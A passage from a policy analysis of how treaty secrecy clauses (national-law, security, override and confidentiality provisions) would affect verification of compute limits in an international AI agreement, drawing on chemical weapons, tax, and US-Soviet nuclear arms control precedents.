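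Article 27 doesn't protect the official who files the declaration from prosecution at home. Only her state can protect her, by changing its law or giving her permission to file it.

Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state can argue that its consent to a treaty is invalid because it broke a domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The rule must be fundamentally important, and the breach must be obvious to any state following normal practice and acting in good faith. A president who ratified an AI agreement after parliament had publicly rejected it might meet this test. A secrecy statute would not, because it limits what officials may disclose and does not govern who may bind the state.

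Even a real constitutional defect seldom invalidates a state's consent to a treaty. In 2002 the International Court of Justice rejected Nigeria's argument that a boundary agreement with Cameroon was invalid because Nigeria's head of state had signed it without the approval that Nigerian law required. The Court said that states have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional law. A state can also lose the argument if it knows about the defect but still files quarterly declarations for a year, because the other members can reply under Article 45 that it has accepted the treaty.

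A state that wants an exception can try to add one when it joins by making a reservation, a unilateral statement that changes how part of the treaty applies to that state. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they would defeat its object and purpose, and it normally treats twelve months of silence from another member as acceptance. Reservations are reciprocal, so if one state reserves the right to leave its military chips out of its reports, a member that accepts this may leave its own out of the reports it owes that state.

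A state can use a reservation to widen a narrow exception that took months to negotiate, so an AI agreement should prohibit reservations to the reporting duty. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to any of its articles. The problem hardly arises in an agreement between two states, because a reservation then amounts to a new offer that the other state can refuse.

### A duty to test the clauses on

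The clauses are easier to compare if they all apply to the same duties. Suppose each state must declare every covered run before it starts, giving the site, the start date and a range for the number of chips. It must also report its total number of AI chips every quarter.

The declaring state hosts the run from the worked example, which uses 100,000 chips at a commercial site, and has another 30,000 chips at a military site. One domestic statute makes everything about the military site a state secret, and another forbids officials to disclose a company's chip numbers. The verifier has good reason to ask about the military chips, because at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months.

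If the treaty contains no exception, the state has to report all of this. If either statute stops it, it is in breach.

### National-law clauses

A national-law clause lets a state withhold information that its own law forbids it to share. The IAEA's 1980 *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* has one of the plainest. Members must protect nuclear material during international transport and tell other states concerned about thefts. But under Article 6(2), they need not provide "any information which they are not permitted to communicate pursuant to national law". The article also exempts information that would jeopardise a state's security or the physical protection of nuclear material.

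Members later amended the convention, and the changes took effect on 8 May 2016 (IAEA, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2021). The amended Article 6 keeps the exception and extends it to the protection of nuclear facilities.

Such a wide exception does little harm in this convention. A state that has lost plutonium has its own reason to tell its neighbours, since it wants their help finding it. Sharing details of guards and locks would mostly help thieves. And the convention does not provide for inspectors to count plutonium, so no count depends on the withheld information.

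The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (text from the Centre for International Law) contains a still wider clause. States report on the safety of their civilian nuclear power plants, and other members review the reports at regular meetings. Article 27 preserves the "rights and obligations of the Contracting Parties under their law to protect information". Because the clause covers "rights", a state can rely on a law that merely allows it to keep information secret, whereas the 1980 convention's national-law exception requires a law that forbids disclosure. Article 27 gives personal data, commercial confidentiality and national security as examples. Members may use protected information only for the purpose for which they received it.

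A similar phrase in the same convention has a different meaning. Article 4, reproduced on the Red Cross federation's disaster law site (IFRC, 2020), requires each state to take the necessary measures "within the framework of its national law". The most natural reading is that a state carries out its duties through its own statutes and regulators, not that inadequate statutes release it from those duties. But a state that wants to withhold a report will argue for the second reading, so a drafter who intends only the first should avoid the phrase in a reporting article.

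Under a national-law clause like the one from 1980, the declaring state in the example could lawfully withhold the military figures, the developer's chip range and the national total. It might still report the start date if no statute protects that information. The verifier would then know that a run was starting but would have no figures to check its size or rule out another run.

The clause also gives states unequal duties, because a state with a broad secrecy law has to share less information than one with a narrow law. A state can reduce its duties further after signing. Article 6(2) is not limited to laws that existed in 1980, so a government that regrets its promise can pass a new statute and rely on it. The duty of good faith should rule out a law passed only to escape the treaty, but a state can claim that the law had another purpose. Parliaments can also act quickly, as Iran's did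 in 2025 when it voted to suspend cooperation with nuclear inspectors. An AI agreement could avoid much of this by listing in an annex the laws each state may rely on, in the versions in force when that state signs.

Laws that allow disclosure with official approval cause a subtler problem. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a state is probably "not permitted" to report a figure until its minister approves, even if the minister could do so at any time. The state can therefore keep relying on the exception by never giving approval.

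A drafter could respond by limiting the clause to information that no official has the power to release, but the results would be odd. The US President can declassify most military information, so the United States would have to report its military chips. A chip count that a company gave the government in confidence would still be exempt, because no official can waive the Trade Secrets Act. In China, most of the relevant laws let some authority approve disclosure, so China would have to report nearly everything, and Beijing would notice the difference. The effect of any clause that relies on domestic law will depend on how each country divides power between its executive and its legislature, which has little to do with what the verifier needs.

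### Security exceptions

A security exception lets a state withhold information to protect its essential security interests, regardless of its domestic law. The best-known version is Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, under which no member has to furnish "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests".

The words "it considers" appear to leave the decision to the state. Article 302 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 omits them, protecting information "the disclosure of which is contrary to the essential interests of its security". It also expressly preserves the right to use the convention's procedures for settling disputes. This wording makes it easier for a tribunal to examine whether disclosure would really cause harm. Courts have sometimes reviewed claims made under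 the "it considers" wording, as the EU's Court of Justice did with Finland's customs declarations, but a verifier would prefer not to rely on such review.

Unlike national-law clauses, security exceptions don't cover ordinary trade secrets or personal data. In the example, the state would have to report the commercial run even though a statute protects the developer's figures. But a state can use a security exception to withhold a fact that no statute protects, which a national-law clause wouldn't allow.

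The military site would fall within the exception under either wording. Under the GATT wording, the state could probably also withhold its national total, because anyone could subtract the commercial chip count from it to get the military figure. An exception meant for one site would then remove the most useful number in the declaration, and without that number the verifier can't rule out a second covered run.

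The exception would also matter more in an AI agreement than in a trade agreement. Trade policy mostly concerns tariffs, quotas and subsidies, so a government can withhold military information without hiding much of that policy. An AI agreement would exist largely because governments think advanced models affect their security. A state could sincerely claim that its largest commercial training run concerns its essential security interests, and other members would find that claim hard to dispute if the exception included the words "it considers".

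A drafter can limit the damage by choosing the law of the sea wording and specifying what the exception covers. For example, it could protect the location and use of chips at military sites but not their number. It could also require a state to announce when it is withholding information, which neither Article XXI(a) nor Article 302 does. Without such a rule, the other members may not be able to tell an incomplete declaration from a complete one.

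### Override clauses

An override clause forbids a state to rely on a named domestic secrecy rule. The standard example is Article 26(5) of the Model Tax Convention, a template published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that states copy into their treaties with one another. Article 26 requires tax authorities to exchange information, but for decades some countries refused requests because their laws protected bank secrecy. In 2005 the OECD added paragraph 5, under which a state may not "decline to supply information solely because the information is held by a bank".

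The clause leaves most other exceptions in place. Paragraph 3 of the same article still lets a state refuse to disclose trade secrets or information whose release would be contrary to public policy. The clause bars only refusals based "solely" on a bank holding the records, so a Swiss authority can still refuse if the records would reveal a customer's secret manufacturing process. Paragraph 2 requires the receiving state to keep the information secret and to use it mainly for tax purposes, which makes the override easier to accept.

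Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland at first reserved the right to leave paragraph 5 out of their treaties. They withdrew these reservations in March 2009, shortly before a G20 summit in London at which large economies were threatening action against tax havens. An override clause can therefore lead reluctant states to give up a secrecy rule that matters a great deal to them, but these states resisted the clause for four years, although it was well drafted, and accepted it only after a few weeks of pressure.

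An AI agreement could override commercial confidentiality in the same way. It could bar states from withholding an item on the agreed list solely because a cloud provider holds it in confidence or because it is a company's business secret. In the example, the state would have to report the developer's chip range and change the statute that prevents it from doing so. The clause would not affect the military site, where disclosure would depend on the treaty's other exceptions.

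The override should name the items it covers, because a general override of trade secrets would also reach source code and model weights. Companies would oppose a general override much more strongly than a duty to report a range of chip numbers.

### A duty to report with a confidentiality annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 protects confidential information mostly after a state has reported it. States must declare their chemical weapons and many civilian factories that make or use chemicals of concern. The articles on declarations contain no general exception for facts that national law protects. Article VII requires each state to adopt the measures it needs to carry out its obligations, and a Confidentiality Annex governs how the international organisation treats the information it receives. Under the annex, the organisation must "require only the minimum amount of information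 and data necessary" for its work. A state may mark its information as confidential, which affects how inspectors and staff handle it but not whether the state has to supply it.

Confidential data can still reach rivals, because under the annex the organisation routinely gives members the data they need to be assured that others are complying, including states' annual declarations. A company that wants to keep a figure from a foreign competitor's government therefore has to check which information the duty requires.

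The negotiators made some items less sensitive at that stage. For chemicals with large commercial uses, a factory's annual production appears as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The range shows which plants are large but hides their exact output. An AI agreement could use ranges for chip numbers in the same way, and a state would have less need for an exception because it would never have to report the exact figure.

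Under this type of clause, the state in the example has to report everything on the list, including the commercial run and the 30,000 military chips, though it can mark both entries as confidential. If its statutes forbid the disclosure, it has to amend them. The treaty would give the verifier excellent data if states joined it and trusted the verifier to keep secrets.

### The 1999 US-Russian agreement

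In the 1990s the United States paid for fences, sensors and accounting systems at Russian sites that held material for nuclear weapons. It wanted to check whether the work had been done, but Russian law restricted access to some of the places where it was carried out. The two governments directly addressed this conflict in an agreement signed in Moscow on 2 October 1999, which the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) reprints.

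Article IV required Russia to take all necessary measures, in accordance with Russian legislation, to give American representatives access to the places where the joint work was going on. If Russian legislation restricted access, the US Department of Energy and Russia's Ministry for Atomic Energy had to develop "alternative flexible, nonintrusive and mutually acceptable methods" that needed no access. Under a national-law clause, Russia could have cited its statute without having to develop an alternative.

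Under Article V, the two governments agreed not to exchange US classified information or Russian state secrets. They could share less sensitive information if its owner marked it "sensitive" or "konfidentsialnaya". The receiving government then had to protect it under its own law, limit the number of people who saw it, use it only for the agreement and get written consent before passing it to anyone else. The agreement also specified the legal category each country would use. Russia would treat marked American papers as "limited-distribution official information", and the United States would treat marked Russian papers as "foreign government information".

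Naming these categories was sensible because a promise of confidentiality is worth more when the official who receives a document knows which existing rule applies to it. It also meant the drafters didn't have to invent a new system. An AI agreement could name the corresponding categories in each member's law.

In the worked example, this type of clause would let the state keep the military site closed and leave its classified figures out of the declaration. But the state would have to work out another way with the verifier to show that the 30,000 chips were not doing a covered run. The state could send the commercial figures to the verifier as marked information, but would still need domestic permission to do so.

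The 1999 text has two weaknesses for this purpose. The words "mutually acceptable" give each side a veto, and the agreement sets no deadline for finding an alternative. The joint committee that reviewed the work also decided by consensus, so it couldn't break a deadlock. The United States could still apply pressure because it was paying for the work and could refuse to fund more of it at a site it couldn't check. A verifier of AI limits would have no such funding to withhold, so the treaty has to specify what happens if the talks fail.

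The checks also had a different purpose from AI verification. The Americans were checking that equipment worked and that Russia used the help as agreed, and Russia wanted the equipment. Under an AI agreement, a state would have to prove that it was not secretly doing something it might very much want to do. A substitute method that was good enough for the Department of Energy to check a fence might not be good enough for Beijing or Washington to check 30,000 chips. The US-Russian agreement is still a useful precedent because it shows that two nuclear rivals could agree in advance on what to do when secrecy law blocks access.

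### Secrecy wording in AI agreements

The MIRI draft comes closest to the chemical weapons type. Its articles on training reports and chip registers contain no exception for information that national law protects. Under Article X, the part of the technical body that collects information "takes precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". This covers how the body handles secrets it learns while carrying out the agreement, and gives no state a right to withhold information. Scher and colleagues point to similar wording in nuclear safeguards agreements, which require the IAEA to take "every precaution". Their draft is slightly weaker because it omits "every", and a government's lawyers would probably ask for that word to be added.

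The draft also lets the technical body refuse to approve a training run if a state doesn't give it enough access to the training data. A developer that wants to train a model therefore has a strong reason to solve its legal problems first. This works well for activities that need approval, but it does nothing about a military site that a state never mentions.

The draft's rule of unfiltered sharing with the United States and China also covers inspection results. But inspectors who visit a suspicious site may pass on to the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the agreement. If an inspector's notes mention an unrelated weapons project, it isn't clear which rule applies. Another version of the draft, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits what inspectors may pass on but doesn't include the duty to share everything. A defence ministry would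 find that version easier to accept, though the United States and China might trust it less.

The most far-reaching override in the MIRI draft protects whistleblowers. Members may not prosecute, imprison or otherwise punish anyone, expressly including public officials, who in good faith gives the coalition credible information about a violation. Any non-disclosure contract that would stop such a report is void. In the example, if the state illegally left its military chips out of the register, an officer could report them to the coalition and the state could not punish her under its secrecy law. Unlike the OECD clause, which stops states from citing bank secrecy to one another, this one would stop them from enforcing state secrecy against their own staff. It might work better than any inspection, so governments are likely to resist it strongly.

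The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires states to report on the measures they have taken to carry it out, but not on their chips. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover matters of national defence.

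Such an exclusion removes whole activities from a treaty, whereas a security exception removes only information about them. Under a security exception, the state in the example has a duty to report its 30,000 military chips and needs a reason each time it doesn't. Under an exclusion, it has no such duty, so its declaration would be complete without them. If the commercial developer were training its model for an intelligence service, the state could probably leave out that training run too.

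The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed the convention on the first day, and might not have signed without the exclusion. A human rights treaty with this exclusion still has plenty of civilian activity to regulate. But in an agreement that limits compute, the same exclusion would leave out some of the chips that other states worry about most.

### What each clause would give the verifier

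The table shows how the clauses apply to the example if both domestic statutes remain in force and the treaty contains no other exception.

| Clause | Commercial run | 30,000 military chips | Who decides at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Must report | Must report | Nobody; the duty is fixed |
| National-law clause (1980 wording) | May withhold protected figures | May withhold | The state's legislature and officials |
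| Security exception (GATT wording) | Must report, unless the state claims a security interest | May withhold, probably with the national total | The state |
| Override of commercial secrecy | Must report | Must report, unless the treaty adds a security exception | Nobody, for the named items |
| Duty with confidentiality annex | Must report; may mark as confidential | Must report; may mark as confidential | The state, but only on the marking |
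| 1999 model | Must report; may mark as sensitive | May withhold, but must help to find another check | The state, then both sides together |
| National security exclusion | Must report, unless the work serves national security | No duty to report | The state |

The usual argument for wide exceptions is that more governments will sign if they can join without changing their secrecy laws or fighting their defence ministries. The United States concluded that it needed no new legislation to comply with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. By contrast, it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until 1998, and a five-year delay would be very long for an AI agreement.

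A wider exception doesn't necessarily attract more members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrow exception and 193 parties, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety has a much wider one and roughly half as many parties. The comparison is unfair, because many countries have no nuclear power plants and see little reason to join the nuclear convention. The chemical convention also gives countries a good reason to join by restricting trade in some chemicals with those that stay out. Still, its membership shows that states will accept a narrow exception if they want what the treaty offers.

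Narrow exceptions for national law produce data only from states that join the treaty and comply with it. A government that accepts a strict duty but can't get the necessary statute through its legislature will break the treaty in the first quarter. An honest request for an exception would have been better for everyone. A very strict clause can also lead a state to hide a site when a looser clause would have let it admit that it was withholding information.

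The right clause depends on what the agreement is for. If states only promise to warn one another about serious AI accidents, a national-law clause is probably good enough, because the state that gives the warning often wants help or wants to avoid a misunderstanding. If they promise to stay below a compute limit, the same clause would make the promise nearly impossible to check.

For a compute limit, the most workable choice seems to be a combination. The text could say roughly the following:

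1. Each state shall supply every item listed in the annex, and may make no reservation to this article.
2. No state may withhold an item solely because a law or contract protects it as a company's secret.
3. A state may withhold the location and use of chips at a military site if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It must include the number of those chips in its national total.
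4. A state that withholds an item must say so in writing. Within 60 days it must agree with the verifier on a check that does not need the item. Until they agree, the verifier shall treat the chips as available for an undeclared run.
5. The verifier may use the information only to check compliance, and may pass marked items to others only with the consent of the state that supplied them.

The last sentence of paragraph 4 puts pressure on the state, as American money did under the 1999 agreement. In the example, the 30,000 military chips provide 2.7 million chip-days every 90 days, more than twice the 1.2 million that could be enough for a covered run. The state would therefore exceed any cautious limit on unexplained capacity until it agreed to a check.

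Defence ministries would object most to the second sentence of paragraph 3, since it reveals how many AI chips the armed forces have. A state could offer a range instead, but a range of 10,000 to 50,000 chips would let it hide enough capacity for a covered run. Negotiators could allow the range and raise the compute threshold, so that any chips hidden within the range could not complete a covered run between two reports. The agreement would then permit larger training runs to keep the military's number secret, and the governments most worried about those runs may prefer to disclose the number.

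## How secrecy law limited nuclear arms agreements

Defence ministries raised the same objection in nuclear arms negotiations. Between 1972 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed agreements limiting nuclear missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. None required either country to report its total number of warheads.

An American statute made some of this information very difficult to share, but both governments also withheld much that no statute required them to withhold. Anyone who takes the nuclear treaties as a model for AI needs to distinguish legal restrictions from governments' own choices, because changing the law helps only where the law prevented sharing.

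### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear information in a separate legal category called Restricted Data. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers often call this information "born secret" because its subject alone places it in the category, without any official having to read or stamp it. By contrast, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 2024) defines ordinary "defense information" as information in a category that an agency with the power to classify has determined to concern national defence.

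Restricted Data can include ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 the government obtained a court order barring the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make such ideas secret.

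The President has a small part in releasing Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, let the Atomic Energy Commission declassify data if publication posed no undue risk to national defence. The Energy Department now has this power. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree, and the President decides only if the two departments disagree. He can put pressure on both because he appoints their heads, but the Act doesn't let him release the data himself, as he can a classified satellite photograph.

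The two departments can also move military data out of the category and protect them as ordinary defence information. They have done this with much of the information about warhead numbers and locations, which the armed forces need. But while such data stay secret, the Act still forbids giving them to another country without an agreement for cooperation.

An agreement for cooperation is a formal agreement whose contents Congress has partly fixed in advance. For example, another part of Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the partner to give a guaranty covering any Restricted Data it receives. The President has to approve the agreement, and Congress then has 60 days of session to block it by joint resolution.

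Until 1994, the Atomic Energy Act let the United States share data on civilian nuclear energy with other countries, but only allies could receive military data. Allies that contributed substantially to mutual defence could receive data to make plans, train their forces and build compatible delivery systems. The United States could share weapon design data only with allies that had already made substantial progress with atomic weapons, to help improve those weapons, as it did with Britain. None of these provisions covered showing Soviet inspectors the inside of a warhead, so a president who wanted to do that would have had to ask Congress to change the law.

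No equivalent statute makes information about AI, such as a chip count or a training run, a state secret from the start. Any AI data that are classified resemble ordinary classified information, which the President can release.

The two fields overlap slightly, because a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may contain Restricted Data in its questions or expected answers. Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data also covers a weapon design that a model works out by itself. Officials would need an agreement for cooperation before they could send this material to a foreign verifier. The simplest way to avoid sending it is for the declaration to report only whether the model passed.

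Congress could create a similar category for AI, for instance to protect the weights of the most capable models. If it does, the statute should include an exception for verification from the start, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, which went without one for forty years.

### The dismantlement test of 1967–69

In 1966 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union dismantle nuclear weapons and transfer the highly enriched uranium to peaceful uses under international safeguards. The United States would contribute 60 tonnes if the Soviet Union contributed 40. Between 1967 and 1969, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency worked with the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to test whether inspectors could verify the dismantlement (Hafemeister, *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*).

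The inspectors monitored 40 real warheads due for disassembly and 32 fakes. At the Pantex plant in Texas, they watched workers take the weapons apart. At Rocky Flats in Colorado, they followed the warheads' cores as workers separated them into plutonium, uranium and other residue. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers melted the uranium parts and cast them into ingots. At Paducah in Kentucky, workers sorted what they could salvage and disposed of the classified remains. The inspectors carried cameras, scales, Geiger counters and portable neutron and gamma-ray detectors, and collected samples for laboratory analysis.

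Nobody tried to hide classified information during the test, because it relied on unrestricted viewing to verify that dismantlement was taking place. The agency's January 1969 report concluded that such inspections would reveal classified information, and added that this information "could be protected by redesign of facilities and equipment".

This finding applies only to inspections with open access, because the test couldn't show how much inspectors would have learned if the plants had covered the sensitive parts. The test is also poor evidence that secrecy law stopped a treaty. The Atomic Energy Act would have kept Soviet inspectors from seeing what the American inspectors saw, but the Soviet Union had not accepted the proposal.

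Redesigning a weapons plant is slow and expensive, so the advice was hard to follow. Governments could follow it much more cheaply in data centres that have not been built yet.

### Why the treaties counted missiles

The table lists what each country received from the other under the main agreements. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

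| Agreement | What the other side received | What stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | No official list of Soviet forces; each side relied on its own satellites and other surveillance | Warheads |
| SALT II (1979, never in force) | Numbers of launchers and bombers by type | Warhead stockpiles |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Numbers, sites and photographs of missiles; inspections | The warheads, which the owner could remove before destroying a missile |
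| Presidential pledges (1991–92) | Announcements | Any monitoring |
| START I (1991) | Numbers, sites and technical data; missile test data; inspections | Warheads in storage and for short-range weapons |
| New START (2010) | Numbers of deployed warheads; a serial number for each missile; some test data; inspections | Warheads in storage and for short-range weapons |

Secrecy was only one reason for leaving out the stockpiles. Hafemeister points out that ballistic missiles were the main means of delivering warheads, and that missiles, silos, submarines and bombers were much harder to hide than warheads. The number of missiles that could quickly reach the other country was a better measure of the danger than the number of warheads in a depot. A modern missile or bomber typically cost the United States about ten times as much as the warheads it carried, so destroying it made rearmament much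 more difficult.

Secrecy made warheads harder to check. Information barriers, which can confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, were not yet available, and neither government would accept the intrusion that verifying warhead limits required. For the United States, both law and preference were obstacles. Soviet secrecy extended beyond warhead designs. In the SALT I talks, the Soviet delegation did not provide official figures even for missiles that American satellites had already photographed. By 1979 the Soviet Union was willing to provide such figures, and the SALT II documents listed 1,398 Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles.

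The negotiators dealt with warheads mainly through counting rules. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. For example, *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (Woolf 2002) lists 104 missiles in Kazakhstan with ten warheads each, for a total of 1,040. A missile of that type carrying only six warheads would still have counted as ten.

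An AI agreement could also use a counting rule, by attributing to each chip the most operations it could perform in the reporting period. The 130,000 chips in the last section's example could perform about 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at peak speed, so the state would count as able to do ten covered runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its chips did. This would work for a treaty that caps total computing capacity. It can't verify a limit on individual training runs, because the count is the same whether the chips serve ordinary customers or train a prohibited model.

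Leaving stored warheads out of the treaties left the United States unsure how many Russia had. In 1991 and 1992 American, Soviet and Russian presidents promised to withdraw and destroy thousands of tactical warheads, which are for short-range weapons, but they didn't provide for monitoring. Russian officials later claimed to be dismantling around 2,000 a year. Woolf notes that the United States couldn't confirm this, and that by the end of 2001 reports of Russia's remaining tactical warheads ranged from 7,000 to 12,000. The US Senate had anticipated the problem when it approved START I in 1992, and required the President to seek ways of monitoring stored warheads in any later treaty that reduced strategic arms.

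### Measurements at Votkinsk and covers on warheads

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The SS-25 travelled in a larger canister, so the Soviet Union could have hidden an SS-20 inside one. The United States wanted to rule this out without an unlimited right to examine a permitted Soviet missile.

Under the treaty, the Americans kept a permanent monitoring station outside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia from 1988 to 2001. Their inspectors could measure the length and weight of objects entering and leaving, and could X-ray any shipping container large enough to hold an SS-20. The X-rays showed the length and diameter of the missile's first stage. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also look at a missile inside its canister and measure it. Factory staff didn't know in advance which canister the inspectors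 would choose, so hiding even one banned missile was risky. Soviet inspectors monitored an American rocket engine plant in Utah in the same way. Such a station needed about 30 inspectors and cost about $10 million a year.

Inspectors also had to tell the two missiles apart at bases where SS-25s had replaced SS-20s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so a neutron detector outside the canister would measure a different pattern for each. Hafemeister says this revealed nothing critical about the design of the warheads. The procedure was too complicated to negotiate into the treaty text, so the two governments left it to a joint commission, which later agreed on the detectors.

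The measurements worked because the treaty only required inspectors to determine whether a missile was an SS-20, and a few dimensions and the number of radiation sources were enough to do that. The United States had no agreement for cooperation that would have let it share Restricted Data with the Soviet Union, but these checks didn't require one.

Under START I, the host country used a simpler method to hide warheads during inspections. Each side could make ten visits a year to check that a missile carried no more warheads than the counting rule attributed to it. Before the inspectors arrived, the host put an opaque cover over the warheads, which showed a bulge for each one. If there were too many bulges, the host could allow a radiation measurement to show that the extra object wasn't a warhead.

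Russia later complained about the covers. It was satisfied with the American procedure for the Peacekeeper missile, because its inspectors could see the whole covered front section in a maintenance building. But they couldn't see the Minuteman and Trident missiles as completely, and they worried about hidden capacity for more warheads. The United States considered its procedures lawful under the treaty. Because a cover that protects a secret can also hide a violation, an AI agreement should specify what inspectors must still be able to see.

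### The attempt to exchange stockpile data

After the Cold War the two governments tried to share the kind of data the treaties had avoided. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin set up a working group on making nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible. That September they agreed to exchange detailed figures on their total stocks of warheads and of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used to make them.

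In 1992 Congress created an exception to the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules. It allowed the President to publish Restricted Data about the American stockpile if the United States and the members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, agreed that each would release such data. The two sides therefore had to publish information that they might have been willing to share with each other in confidence. In October 1994 Congress replaced the exception with a power to share data confidentially.

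The new provision, in the U.S. Code's *International cooperation* section, allows the United States to give another country Restricted Data needed for "the verification of a treaty" or to account for nuclear weapons and materials. The two countries still need an agreement for cooperation, and the President must determine that sharing the data will promote both countries' security interests without unreasonable risk to those interests.

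The United States and Russia could already exchange some information without an agreement to share classified information. In December 1994 they signed *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an agreement to help prevent accidents and thefts, including while warheads were being dismantled. It covered only unclassified information, although either side could mark documents as sensitive, as the 1999 agreement on American aid later allowed. Stockpile totals were still classified, so the 1994 agreement couldn't cover them.

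At a summit in Moscow, the presidents repeated their plan in the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1995), dated 10 May. They promised to negotiate a regular exchange of stockpile data and checks on each other's stores of material from dismantled weapons. They would also seek to conclude "in the shortest possible time" an agreement for cooperation to protect the data. The last sentence read, "No information will be exchanged until the respective arrangements enter into force."

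In the first half of 1995, the United States proposed that it and Russia exchange data on their current stocks of warheads and weapons material, the number of warheads each had dismantled every year since 1980, and the material each had produced every year since 1970, by type, enrichment and location. A senior Russian nuclear official rejected the proposal as too comprehensive for a step-by-step process. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Conclusions from the Russian-U.S. Workshop on Warhead Transparency*, from a meeting of experts in November 1998, also attributes the rejection to the amount of detail.

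Negotiators kept working on the agreement for cooperation regardless, and by December 1995 they had nearly finished the text. The Russian government then halted the talks while it reviewed its policy, and the talks never resumed.

### How far the law was the cause

American law caused delay. Until October 1994, the United States had no legal basis for giving Russia Restricted Data for verification, and even then it needed an agreement for cooperation before it could share any. Experts from both countries concluded in autumn 1994 that effective checks would require some of this data. A joint demonstration of measurements on plutonium from dismantled warheads then stalled because the agreement that would have permitted it wasn't ready. But in November 1995 the two sides agreed to inspect highly enriched uranium without using classified data, and visits to each other's storage sites went ahead.

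The law doesn't explain why the talks ended, however. Congress had changed American law more than a year before Russia stopped the almost complete agreement. Woolf, writing in November 2002, says that Russia had neither passed legislation nor issued the executive decree it needed to exchange classified warhead data. But the Russian president had the power to issue the decree, and Yeltsin had promised the exchange. Russia left the decree unsigned for seven years, which suggests that the delay was deliberate.

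Some Russian refusals went beyond classified data. The United States offered Russian experts an unclassified tour of Pantex, similar to tours it had already offered journalists, if Russia would show them one of its own dismantlement plants. By November 1998 Russia had not accepted. Russian law may have made the return visit difficult, so Russia's failure to accept may not have reflected unwillingness. Russian officials also said they had no money to compile an inventory of their plutonium like the one the United States had already published.

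Matthew Bunn, an American nuclear security expert whom Hafemeister cites, blames a long tradition of tsarist and communist secrecy for making Russia "extraordinarily reluctant to open nuclear secrets". He adds that many American officials were just as unwilling to open their own sites, and that the United States never offered enough money or strategic advantage to overcome Russia's reluctance.

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian highly enriched uranium once Russia had diluted it for use in power stations. Russian secrecy law applied to the facilities involved, but the agreement allowed up to 24 inspections a year at them, as well as a permanent monitoring office. Hafemeister reports that an advance payment of $100 million helped persuade Russia to accept closer monitoring. The comparison with arms agreements is imperfect, because the inspectors were checking uranium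 that Russia wanted to sell, not the number of weapons it meant to keep.

Russian policy was therefore probably the main cause, though American reluctance contributed. The Russian review may not have been only about secrecy, since Russia was in an election season and was arguing with the West about NATO's expansion. The law mattered mainly because it prevented any exchange before the arrangements entered into force, so a government that changed its mind could stop the process just by leaving a document unfinished.

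The 1998 workshop pointed out that the United States could avoid the need for an agreement for cooperation by declassifying the total size of its stockpile. It did so in May 2010, when it announced that it had 5,113 warheads. Russia didn't publish its own total, so removing the American legal obstacle produced only one of the two numbers that Clinton and Yeltsin had wanted. The two countries eventually concluded an agreement for cooperation, but it covered only civilian nuclear energy, and the White House told Congress that it didn't permit transfers of any Restricted Data.

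### Missile test data

Telemetry is the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, such as its acceleration and fuel use. Analysts can use it to estimate how heavy a payload the missile can carry and how many warheads it can release. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't generally cover this information, because most of it concerns the missile rather than the warhead. Governments could therefore decide how much to share.

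SALT II prohibited encrypting missile telemetry only when the encryption impeded verification. The Soviet Union encrypted much of the data from its new missiles, and the two countries argued for years about whether this broke the rule. The dispute was difficult to settle because the United States could not show that the encrypted data mattered for verification without explaining what it could learn from Soviet signals.

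START I banned the encryption and jamming of telemetry from missile test flights, with a few exceptions. It also normally required each side to hand over recordings of the telemetry after every test flight, with the information needed to interpret them. Each side could use this data to check the other's compliance with the treaty's limit on the total payload that missiles could carry.

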